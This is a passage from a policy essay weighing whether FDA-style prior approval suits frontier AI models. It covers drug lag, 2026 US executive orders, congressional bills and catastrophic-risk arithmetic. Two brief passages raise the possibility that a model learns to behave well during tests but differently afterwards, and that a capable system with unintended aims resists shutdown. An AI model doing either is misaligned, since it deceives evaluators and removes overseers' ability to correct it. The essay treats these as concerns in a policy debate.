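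Comparing the years before and after 1992 doesn't test what would happen if approval were abolished, because the FDA could refuse a drug in both periods. Olson, Carpenter, and Grabowski and Wang all studied approved drugs, so their data can't show how many people the rejected ones would have killed or saved.

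## Whether AI rules would cause FDA-style delay

The drug deaths are relevant to AI rules only if an AI regulator would make the same kind of mistake as the FDA. Critics think it would, mainly because they believe officials are blamed when a bad drug harms people but rarely when people die waiting for a good one. A reviewer who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another study, even if the delay is likely to kill more people than the study could save.

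### Schmidt's remark

The best-known evidence for this theory comes from Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner who had denied that drug lag hurt American patients. In a speech to the National Press Club in Washington in October 1974, Schmidt said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, but that committees had held more hearings on its approvals than he could count. He thought it was clear to his staff that they could expect an investigation over a controversial drug only if they approved it.

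Schmidt had his own reasons for complaining about Congress. Two months earlier, FDA reviewers had told a Senate hearing that their managers overruled or transferred people who wanted to reject drugs. If that was true, some of the pressure inside the agency was to approve drugs. Still, a commissioner was well placed to know which decisions got his staff into trouble, and Henry Miller's story about the insulin application fits Schmidt's account.

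The remark also describes Congress as it was in 1974. By 1979 a House subcommittee was holding hearings on slow approvals, and in 1992 Congress tied much of the FDA's funding to its deadlines. Patients now apply pressure too. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys, after parents and members of Congress campaigned for it. The main trial included only twelve boys, and the agency's own reviewers thought it had not shown that the drug worked.

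Officials tend to fear wrongful approval more than wrongful delay, but the tendency is weaker where the people waiting are organised or the law penalises delay.

### Who would put pressure on an AI regulator

Drug companies lobby hard for approval, and the FDA was slow anyway, so lobbying by AI companies would not by itself prevent delay. Rivalry with China might, because it can make wrongful delay embarrassing even if nobody can name a person who died of it. An official who held back an American model while a Chinese company released a better one would immediately face accusations of helping a foreign power, which FDA reviewers don't face when they ask for another trial, and the public could see the better model.

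Wrongly approving an AI model might also embarrass officials less than wrongly approving a drug. If a new model makes fraud slightly easier, or gives slightly worse medical advice than the previous one, the victims are unlikely to trace the harm to an official's decision to allow it. An official who expects no blame for such harms has little reason to look for them.

A disaster would be different, because people would want to know who had allowed the model's release. But the FDA became cautious after disasters, and an AI agency might start work before any comparable AI disaster. It could easily be too lax until the first catastrophe and too strict afterwards. That would be worse than steady overcaution, particularly if the first catastrophe were very large.

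### The White House changes its mind

The Trump administration's response to a new AI model in 2026 was a partial test of these pressures. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave it only to selected partners. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order requiring such models to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before their release (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

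The administration soon retreated after technology companies and other White House officials objected to the idea. The draft order that followed only invited developers to share their models. The White House planned to hold a signing ceremony on 21 May with the heads of leading AI companies, but called it off at the last minute. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the cancellation to doubts among the president and his senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives.

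Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, described the postponed draft as nearly identical. The main difference was that the signed order gave the government up to 30 days of early access to a model, down from up to 90 in the leaked draft. CSIS saw this as a compromise between officials worried about security and officials who shared the industry's fear that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China.

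The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals only with hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides, partly from classified tests, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. This limited release may come well before the public gets the model. The order sets no standard that a model has to meet, and one clause bars its use to authorise a mandatory licence.

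The order was very different from FDA drug approval. CSIS doubted that it would change much in practice, because five major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release.

The theory about blame doesn't predict any of this. The danger was in the news and polls showed that most Americans wanted more regulation, yet the White House dropped the idea of required approval within four weeks. But the officials were political appointees who answered to a president friendly to the industry. Career reviewers at a permanent agency might have behaved differently.

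The retreat was also partial. In July 2026, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, although a White House official denied that it approved releases. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

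Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But by early December, a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

A company can't easily refuse a request from a government that might otherwise use export controls against it, as the government did with Claude Fable. The industry had kept a formal approval rule out of the order, but officials still held models back, without the published test or deadline that a formal rule might have included. Critics of the FDA have good reason to worry about delay here, although an absence of rules caused it.

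### What drug approval depends on

Approval works for medicines partly because the FDA knows what the product is and who makes it, can measure most of the risks, can see whether the maker has run the tests, and can stop people who sell without permission. Carpenter and Ezell examined whether these conditions hold for frontier models and found problems with every one.

A drug's active ingredient is the same molecule in the first trial as in the pharmacy, so the FDA can combine evidence from thousands of people who took it. But an AI developer can change what a model is able to do by retraining part of it or connecting it to new software tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new product. If every update counted, a company that updates its model weekly would always be waiting for approval, but if none did, a company could get a harmless version approved and then change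 it without further review. The FDA already has this problem with AI in medical devices, and lets manufacturers seek approval for planned updates in advance.

Models can also be dangerous before anyone sells them, because an unreleased model is worth stealing, while hardly anyone would want to steal a drug that failed its trials. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run. The FDA has a similar but milder rule that requires companies to file with it before they test a new drug on people.

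Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and those that can are well known. But many more build products on these models, and their choices can make a model safer or more dangerous. They often lack the expertise to test the model properly, and the original developer may not share the information they need. Cheaper training methods could also increase the number of developers.

Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver. They have blood tests that detect the damage, and trials large enough to estimate how common it is. Companies test AI models largely by having people try to provoke bad behaviour, which mostly finds the kinds the testers have thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests used before the 2008 crisis, which did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model might also learn to behave well during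 tests and differently afterwards.

An AI company can test a model privately and choose which results to publish, whereas a large drug trial can't be kept secret because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part. But drug oversight has gaps too. For drugs approved in 2008, companies made 85 commitments to do further studies after approval but had fulfilled only 26 five years later.

**Enforcement.** An unapproved drug is hard to sell in quantity, partly because insurers won't pay for it. AI has no equivalent check, and a model from a country with weaker rules can reach American users over the internet. The best substitute may be to have data-centre operators report large training runs. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that operators could notice it, at least until someone finds a way to train dangerous models with less.

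### What the missing conditions prove

These problems are good reasons not to copy the FDA's rules, but much weaker reasons for leaving AI unregulated, because a danger that is hard to measure may still be large. Carpenter and Ezell say they have not shown that approval is impossible for AI, and they point out that drug regulation helped create several of the conditions it now relies on. For example, the law defines what counts as a new drug, and registration lets the FDA see who is testing what. The first federal drug law gave regulators no veto over new drugs, and the present system took most of a century to develop.

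They suggest that governments could begin with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learn from them how to design stricter ones. They admit this would be a poor plan if the worst accident came first.

The lack of good tests strengthens the critics' argument about delay. In the earlier invented example, a review was worth having if it took less than five months, because it prevented an expected 5,000 deaths and each month of waiting caused 1,000. If poor tests caught only a tenth as much of the danger, the review would prevent an expected 500 deaths, and a wait of more than about two weeks would do more harm than good.

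Poor tests could also make the wait longer. The FDA's demand for two successful trials was rigid, but companies knew roughly when they had done enough. An official who can't say what would show that a model is safe has no obvious point at which to stop asking for more evidence. An AI agency with poor tests might therefore be erratic rather than consistently slow. A cautious official might hold a model for months, while one under industry pressure might pass it in a day, and neither could justify the decision.

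### Approval as a way of getting evidence

Requiring approval can also produce the missing tests. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) includes this among its lessons. It cites Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised on the project, for the point that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to enter the market.

A company will usually release a product on weaker evidence than a regulator would accept, so a regulator with a veto can make it do more research. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies earn the most from their newest products. A company that misleads the FDA about one drug risks trouble with the next, so even a successful one has a reason to be honest. AI developers release new products far more often than drug companies do, so they would need the regulator's goodwill more often.

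If approval produces evidence, some of the wait is worthwhile. Leaving an application unread for months helps nobody, but spending those months on a good trial can help patients for decades, as the beta-blocker trials did by showing which patients should take the drugs.

The AI Now Institute also wants developers to show that their products work, arguing that nobody can weigh AI's risks against its benefits without evidence of both. This would fill a gap, but it could lead to delays like the longest ones in drug regulation. Peltzman and Wardell blamed the 1962 efficacy requirement for much of the drug lag, and a developer that had to prove a model useful before release might also need trials lasting years. Hacking tests like those in the June order could take much less time.

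Proof of efficacy makes more sense for a particular product, such as software that looks for tumours in X-rays, than for a model that people use for thousands of purposes. The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications best. It suggests that regulators of the general models that those applications are built on might learn more from how governments handle risks to the whole financial system. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

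Some critics of the comparison say the FDA handles unexpected risks badly. They cite Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. A former employee told the FDA in 2005 that Ranbaxy had invented test data, but many of its drugs stayed on sale for years, and the company did not plead guilty until 2013. They also cite opioids. The FDA approved the painkiller OxyContin in 1995 for patients who would take it as directed, and was slow to respond when people began crushing the tablets and addiction spread.

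This is a serious objection to an FDA for AI, since the worst AI risks may be ones nobody has listed. But it is almost the opposite of the complaint about beta blockers, because in both cases the FDA trusted a product too much and reacted too slowly once it was on sale. The AI Now Institute also finds the agency weakest at this stage. However strict or lenient an AI regulator was before release, it would need ways to learn of problems afterwards and the power to withdraw a model quickly.

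### How long the wait would be

The FDA's own review of an ordinary drug now takes about ten months, or 6 to 8 percent of the 10 to 15 years that critics quote. Discovery and testing take up most of the rest. An AI agency could therefore be much quicker than the FDA if it required little new testing, but not if it required clinical trials.

For a company, the 30-day delay in the signed order is about as bad as a ten-month FDA review, because AI models go out of date quickly. If a company replaces a model after 10 to 15 months, a 30-day wait takes up 7 to 10 percent of that time. A new drug often has about a dozen years on the market before generic copies arrive, and a ten-month review takes up about 7 percent of that. The 90-day delay in the leaked draft would be roughly three times as bad.

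For people whose lives depend on a product, only the length of the delay matters. If a model would save 12,000 lives a year, a 30-day delay would lead to about 1,000 deaths, a 90-day delay to about 3,000, and a ten-month delay to 10,000. A rule would cause these deaths only if the company would otherwise have released the model sooner. A developer that spends the last month before release on its own safety tests could give the government access during that month without delaying the release.

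A rule that delays a company's internal use of a model can also slow progress far more than one that delays only its release by the same number of days. Suppose a company develops five models in a row, and each has to spend 30 days with the government. If only release has to wait, the company can build the next model in the meantime, and the fifth comes out 30 days late. If internal use has to wait too, and the company uses each model to help build the next, the delays could add up, and the fifth could be 150 days late.

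A time limit can also fail, as the FDA's six-month limit for drug reviews did in the 1970s. The June order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for agreeing on the trusted partners, so a developer that cooperates fully could wait more than 30 days.

### Which bills require approval

Since 1962, drug companies have needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the FDA didn't object. This matters for the theory about blame, because an official takes more personal risk by signing an approval than by not objecting. Bills on frontier AI differ in the same way, with some requiring a regulator's approval and others letting developers proceed unless the regulator objects.

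Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the modern FDA because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the bill on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official.

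The other two main proposals are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three proposals. Both would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but neither has a general licensing system like Schiff's.

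| Proposal | Must a developer get approval before release? | Who tests the models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | No general licence, but models must meet federal standards and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act | No, but the government can block dangerous models | Independent organisations |

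Two other proposals are harder to classify. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most powerful AI systems for government testing before sale. The testing programme would be in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A year later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a draft by Senate negotiators that combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, whereas none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

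If officials behave as Schmidt described, the MONITOR Act is the most likely of the three to cause long waits for release, because a model would stay off the market until somebody approved it. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing release whenever the agency missed a deadline, as the 1938 law did for drugs. But an understaffed agency would then let dangerous models through by default.

The SAFE AI Act could nonetheless slow AI progress more. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, and delays at that stage can add up. It would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues think would amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would deliberately delay useful models, even if every official worked quickly. Hiring more reviewers would not remove that delay,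 so supporters of the limit would have to argue that the added safety is worth the forgone benefits.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

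## Limited drug harms and shared AI catastrophe

Someone who expects an AI regulator to be slow can still want one, because an AI system might do far more harm than any drug can. People who give this answer usually argue that a bad drug harms its users until a regulator withdraws it, while an AI catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity and might be impossible to reverse. They usually also argue that AI harms could be correlated, since one failure could harm everyone together, whereas bad drugs harm different patients at different times.

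### What a regulator can undo

Most dangerous drugs harm only the people who take them or their unborn children, so the harm usually ends fairly soon after sales do. In each country that withdrew thalidomide, for example, the last affected babies were born about eight months later. Doctors also know where to look for harm. Carpenter and Ezell point out that cancer medicine has a subfield that studies the heart damage cancer treatments cause.

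Regulators have no such established warning signs for an AI catastrophe, and Carpenter and Ezell rank this among the biggest obstacles to copying the FDA. They also think AI risks could be "highly diffusive and contagious". A dangerous model from one country could harm people in another country that had banned it, so they expect international agreement on rules to matter far more for AI than for medicines.

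An AI disaster could be irreversible for several reasons. A model is a computer file, and once somebody has published or stolen it, no regulator can recall every copy. A terrorist might use a model to design a virus, which would keep spreading after its developer switched the model off. Some researchers also fear that a very capable system with aims its makers didn't intend would prevent people from shutting it down.

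Most AI failures are not catastrophic. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes, much faster than anyone could recover a drug from people's homes. AI is therefore easier to correct than drugs are when it causes everyday harms such as bad medical advice. The argument based on the size of the possible harm supports requiring approval only for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

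### The same expected deaths

Suppose regulators approve 1,000 drugs, each with an independent 1 percent chance of killing 1,000 people. On average, ten of the drugs turn out to be deadly and 10,000 people die. Now suppose they approve one AI system with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is again 10,000.

| | 1,000 drugs | One AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
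| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 3,150 | About 99,500 |
| Chance that nobody dies | Less than 1 in 20,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that a million people die | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The standard deviation measures how far the result typically falls from the average. The death toll from the drugs would be between 3,000 and 20,000 in more than 99 percent of cases, whereas the AI system would kill either no one or a million people.

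Expected deaths add up the same way whether or not the risks are linked, so correlation alone gives someone who only wants to minimise expected deaths no reason to prefer the drugs to the AI system. Correlation matters if society can learn, recover or try again after a small disaster but not after a large one.

Learning from an early disaster can prevent many later deaths. Suppose the drugs arrive one at a time, and the first disaster leads to a safety test that halves the risk of every later drug. The first disaster comes after about 100 drugs on average, so the expected total falls from 10,000 deaths to about 5,500. With the single AI system, any lesson would come after all the deaths. American drug law developed through small disasters of this kind, first sulfanilamide and then thalidomide.

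The concern that humanity couldn't recover is weaker for a catastrophe that kills a million people. That would be terrible, but COVID-19 killed many times that number and most institutions kept working. The concern requires a much larger catastrophe, such as one that kills nearly everyone.

### Thalidomide, tetanus and polio

Drug harms can be large and shared. Everyone who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so a dangerous drug can injure many people. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies in dozens of countries.

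Biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, come closer to the AI case. In 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment made from the blood of a horse that had tetanus. Congress passed a law on biological products the following year. Carpenter and Ezell note that the law gave the government something like the power to approve vaccines, decades before it had a similar power over ordinary drugs.

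The Cutter polio vaccine of 1955 harmed people who had never taken it. Officials licensed it after a few hours' deliberation, and some batches contained live virus. Most of the 204 people who developed polio caught it from a vaccinated relative or neighbour. Resistant bacteria can also harm people who never took antibiotics, which is why even Gieringer accepted that these drugs might need stricter rules.

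Governments already treat some medicines more strictly when their harms can spread, so it would be consistent to do the same for AI. But the medical cases were recoverable. Cutter recalled its vaccine about two weeks after the launch, and vaccination later eliminated polio in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell also think contagious medical products are easier to judge than AI models, because specialists in infectious disease know at least some of the warning signs.

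### Betting everything at once

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the argument about irreversibility in terms of gambling in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He was answering Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI. Aaronson had argued that anti-nuclear activists were certain they were saving the world, but had kept it burning fossil fuels by making reactors slow and expensive to build.

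Alexander agreed with him about nuclear power and thought excessive caution had done similar damage in medical research and housing. But he made an exception for AI, because "you never bet everything you've got on a bet, even when it's great".

The Kelly rule gives the share of their money a gambler should stake on a favourable, repeated bet. If the gambler stakes a fraction *f* on an even-money bet, winning multiplies their money by 1 + *f* and losing multiplies it by 1 − *f*. If the chance of winning is *p*, the money grows fastest in the long run when *f* is 2*p* − 1. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the gambler should stake 20 percent of their money each time.

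A gambler who starts with $100, follows the rule for ten rounds and wins six of them ends up with $122. Staking 40 percent each time and winning the same six rounds leaves only $98, despite the favourable odds. A gambler who stakes everything each time has to win all ten rounds to keep anything, and the chance of that is 0.6 percent.

Staking everything still gives the highest average result, about $619 compared with $148 under the Kelly rule. This is because roughly one gambler in 165 finishes with $102,400 and the rest have nothing. A policy that almost always ends in ruin can therefore look excellent when judged by its average result.

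Alexander compares ordinary technologies to small bets. Some fail and hurt people, but society keeps most of its winnings and can bet again. Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything, however good the odds. On this view, it makes sense to approve drugs boldly while being cautious about AI.

The mathematics proves less than this. The Kelly rule maximises long-run growth, but someone who cared only about the average result would be right to stake everything. The rule also assumes that the same bet keeps coming up. *Google Willow*, a post on a mailing list about system safety, criticises similar reasoning by the circle around the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, calling it "facile to the point of irresponsible" to assume that every toss in such cases has the same odds. So nobody can work out the right stake in AI from the formula. The simpler argument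 that still holds is that if humanity dies out, it can't make up for the loss with later successes.

AI development also comes in degrees. Companies built chess programs, then chatbots, then systems that can write software, and people could see how each turned out before relying on the next. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule bets more dollars as their winnings grow, so following the rule might even mean developing AI more boldly over time and slowing down whenever something goes wrong.

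This objection works as long as no single step in AI development can cause a catastrophe. But a model only slightly more capable than the last one could be the first that can help an amateur start a pandemic, and its developers might not know that beforehand. So this is a good objection to stopping all AI research, but a weaker one to testing each new frontier model for that kind of ability.

Refusing to develop AI can also be a very large bet, because advanced AI might prevent a deadly pandemic or some other disaster. Alexander's argument is more convincing as a case for taking longer over the most dangerous steps than for never taking them.

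### Slower adoption while people learn

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a similar choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), without assuming that one mistake would end everything. In their model, a new technology makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be harmful, and people learn more about the danger over time. An industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to give it up, so some of the damage can continue after everyone knows about it.

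Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt a potentially disastrous technology gradually, then speed up as the fear of disaster recedes. They also find that faster improvement in the technology can justify slower adoption if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because an industry that can't abandon the technology is also exposed to the greater damage that later versions could do.

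Their result explains why withdrawal matters so much to the comparison with drugs. People can usually stop taking a drug after it goes on sale, so there is less to gain by waiting. But the model can't show how dangerous AI is, because they had to assume the size of the damage.

The model also gives only partial support to requiring approval before release. Companies in it adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage, but a single rule for every industry is generally not enough to correct this. That suggests stricter rules for the riskiest uses, which is close to what Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended at the 2023 Senate hearing. If people discover the dangers mainly by using the technology, slowing its use also slows the learning. GAO likewise found that many drugs had serious risks that emerged only after approval.

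### Critics of the FDA who want AI rules

Some of the people most worried about AI are also harsh critics of the FDA. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter mainly about AI, attacked the agency throughout the pandemic for being slow on tests and vaccines, often under the heading "FDA Delenda Est" ("the FDA must be destroyed"). Yet in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), he wrote that requiring permission to release "the biggest models of the leading labs" would be good and eventually necessary, provided the procedures were formal and hard to abuse.

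His immediate reason was that a model like Mythos could give hackers the advantage, so people defending computer systems need to have it first. He thought companies could keep releasing every frontier model without checking with anyone only if the models stopped improving much, and he saw no sign of that.

Mowshowitz agrees with critics about the drawbacks of prior approval. He expects it to slow the spread of AI's benefits, favour companies with good connections and give foreign customers a reason to avoid American models. He also expects the government to run the process badly by default. He supports prior approval only for a small number of models, because he thinks they are dangerous enough to justify these drawbacks.

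Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, is a less likely supporter of any AI rule. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he opposes laws on algorithmic pricing and misinformation, rejects most regulation of how businesses and consumers use AI, and comes out against pauses and bans. He says he is not a "doomer". But Mowshowitz reports that Ball makes a rare exception to his opposition to technology regulation for managing catastrophic AI risks. (Both men disliked the White House's plan to vet models, because officials could decide whatever they wanted.)

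Alexander, Mowshowitz and Ball can accept that drug delays killed people and that officials tend to be too cautious. Mowshowitz knows the FDA's failings well, but still thinks a few AI models are dangerous enough to justify some delay. The disagreement is therefore about how many models are that dangerous and how much a rule would reduce the danger.

### When a delay is worth it

Judged by deaths alone, a rule that delays AI is worthwhile if *rN* is greater than *bt*. Here *r* is the amount by which the rule reduces the probability of a catastrophe, *N* is the number of people the catastrophe would kill, *b* is the number of lives the delayed AI would save each year, and *t* is the length of the delay in years.

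Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a rule would delay an AI system that saves a million lives a year by three months. The delay would lead to 250,000 deaths. To prevent at least as many deaths on average, the rule would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 32,000.

A case less favourable to the rule is a one-year delay to a system that would save 60 million lives a year, roughly the number of people who now die annually. The rule would then have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.75 percentage points to offset the deaths from the delay. Neither case is a forecast of what AI will do.

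The required reduction can be small even when the rule works poorly. But it can't be larger than the danger itself, as these examples show:

| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Share of the danger the rule must remove: three months, 1 million lives a year | Share of the danger the rule must remove: one year, 60 million lives a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 0.03 percent | 7.5 percent |
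| 1 percent | 0.3 percent | 75 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 3 percent | Impossible |
| 1 in a million | Impossible | Impossible |

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should accept the three-month delay even if the test is very poor, but if they put it at one in a million, even a perfect test would not justify the delay.

The size of the catastrophe matters just as much. If AI could kill at most a million people, the three-month delay would have to reduce the chance of that by 25 percentage points. Few rules could do so, and hardly anyone thinks the danger from a single model is that high. The safety reply is therefore strongest when the threat is to most of humanity. Counting the people who would otherwise be born later makes it stronger still, though not everyone thinks they should be included.

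A rule has to reduce the danger rather than just postpone it. If the government holds a dangerous model for three months, learns nothing and then allows its release, the catastrophe happens three months later. A pause would have the same problem unless people used the time to find better safeguards. This is one reason to prefer a test that can change the decision over a waiting period of the same length.

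The delay can also be shorter. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reject the idea that safer AI development always means slower progress. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if necessary. Mowshowitz says the Commerce Department's voluntary tests have not noticeably slowed releases. When the delay *t* is close to zero, even a tiny reduction in danger is enough to justify it.

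The 30-day limit in the June 2026 order would also be easy to justify. Delaying the hypothetical model described earlier by 30 days would cause about 1,000 deaths, so the rule would need to reduce the chance of human extinction by only 1 in 8 million to outweigh them. The business costs could still be serious. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Mowshowitz welcomed the change from 90 days to 30 because 90 days was longer than a product cycle. He also thought the supposedly voluntary order would be compulsory in practice.

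### A probability nobody knows

But nobody knows *r*. A gambler can work out the odds of a coin toss, and the FDA can estimate many of a drug's risks from trials. Carpenter and Ezell discuss two worse situations. Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. Under deep ambiguity, they can't even list all the possible events, which Carpenter and Ezell think may be true of AI.

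They also warn against assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Carpenter suggests that AI regulators may need a "speculative pathology", in which working out what could go wrong matters at least as much as estimating how likely it is.

*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* questions whether governments should halt progress over risks they can't quantify accurately. Forecasters usually start from base rates, meaning how often something has happened before, and the base rate of human extinction is zero. The essay concedes that the past is a limited guide. Only a species that has survived so far can calculate its own extinction rate, and machines more capable than people have never existed before. A base rate of zero is a fair reason to ask for strong evidence, but it can't show that the risk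 from a new danger is below 1 in 32,000.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* disputes the danger of runaway AI. It argues that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. If that's right, a rule against runaway AI would prevent very little harm and might cause a good deal. But slow economic change wouldn't rule out a sudden disaster caused by misuse. A model like Mythos would be dangerous in the wrong hands no matter how slowly businesses adopted it.

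Another reply is that people could defend any rule in this way. With 8 billion lives at stake, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives, and somebody can always claim a reduction that small for a rule. Carpenter and Ezell, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, warn that a horrific imagined outcome doesn't justify the most restrictive response. They add that a regulator who imagines the worst case should also consider how people would respond to it.

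The same arithmetic can even support moving faster. If advanced AI would help prevent pandemics, delaying it for three months might raise the chance of extinction from disease by 1 in 32,000, which would cancel the benefit in the first illustration. A tiny probability without evidence can't settle the question either way. Supporters of a rule need to explain how the catastrophe would happen and how the rule would help prevent it.

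Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years, and the Earth was still here. Nobody can give an equally reassuring answer about a new AI model. But for some dangers, such as helping people make biological weapons, testers can at least check whether the model has the necessary abilities.

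In *Quips are what I've got*, Aaronson asked people who wanted to pause AI development whether their reasoning proved too much, and would also have applied to the printing press, radio, aeroplanes and the internet. He didn't rule out that advanced AI might one day need safeguards like those for nuclear weapons, and he said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him to support a pause.

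Congress more or less waited for a tragedy before regulating drugs. Doing the same with AI would be reasonable if smaller disasters came before the largest one, because people would have time to respond, but terrible if humanity couldn't recover from the first big disaster. Mowshowitz argues that when a technology improves this fast, any rule will come too early or too late, and that by the time a rule no longer seems too early, it is already too late.

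### Could regulation raise the risk?

The arithmetic so far depends on a rule reducing the danger. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that regulation would probably increase it. (He is a different writer from Alex Tabarrok, the economist who popularised the invisible graveyard.) Maxwell Tabarrok is similarly sceptical of medical regulation. He wants the FDA's efficacy testing to be "completely non-binding" and would limit its compulsory powers over efficacy to labelling.

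He argues that most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations, who won't vote in the next election. Politicians have stronger reasons to help well-organised groups at home and to gain military power over rival countries. He therefore expects governments to hold back useful civilian AI while racing to build dangerous military systems.

Tabarrok's main example is nuclear technology. Governments regulated it strictly, but they also competed to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and civilian nuclear power stagnated. He also cites the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. He says environmentalists won that law, but it now delays solar and wind farms while oil and gas have exemptions.

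He thinks AI safety campaigners would lose control of their law in the same way. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence could threaten humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which the senator called his own biggest nightmare.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* illustrates the fear with a fictional scene. A researcher wants computing power for what he considers a risk-free experiment on how AI models work inside. The regulator refuses but approves huge training runs for large AI companies and defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, because it sees them as national assets and they already know how to fill in its forms.

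A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* points out that regulating AI companies and funding military AI are separate government decisions, so Tabarrok's worry about an arms race isn't a reason to leave the companies alone. Military systems also rely on companies' commercial research, so slowing the companies would slow the military too.

This is a good answer to the nuclear example. Governments built the bomb before there was a civilian nuclear industry to regulate, so the arms race didn't depend on safety rules for power stations. If anything, the example shows that governments need restraining as well as companies.

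Events since 2024 give both sides some support. Tabarrok wrote that governments would not seriously consider regulating AI systems that act against human interests, but the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how quickly models gain capabilities. The June 2026 order also dealt with a real danger, hacking, and didn't turn into a law about copyright or jobs.

But the order lets the director of the National Security Agency, which itself hacks foreign computers, decide which models it covers. The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos. Mowshowitz says the European Union was pressing for its key firms to get access so they could secure their systems. He couldn't tell whether the White House refused for security reasons, to punish the Europeans or to keep their systems easier to hack. If the refusal left hospitals and power grids with flaws they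 could have fixed, it made a disaster more likely.

A supporter of AI rules has to allow for this possibility. Suppose a rule has a 60 percent chance of working and a 40 percent chance of backfiring, and would change the danger by the same amount either way. On average, it would reduce the danger by only a fifth as much as if it were certain to work. The three-month delay in the first illustration would then be worthwhile only if the rule, when it worked, reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 6,400. A rule more likely to backfire than to work would increase the danger on average, so it would not be justified however many lives were at stake.

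## How certain the benefits of faster AI are

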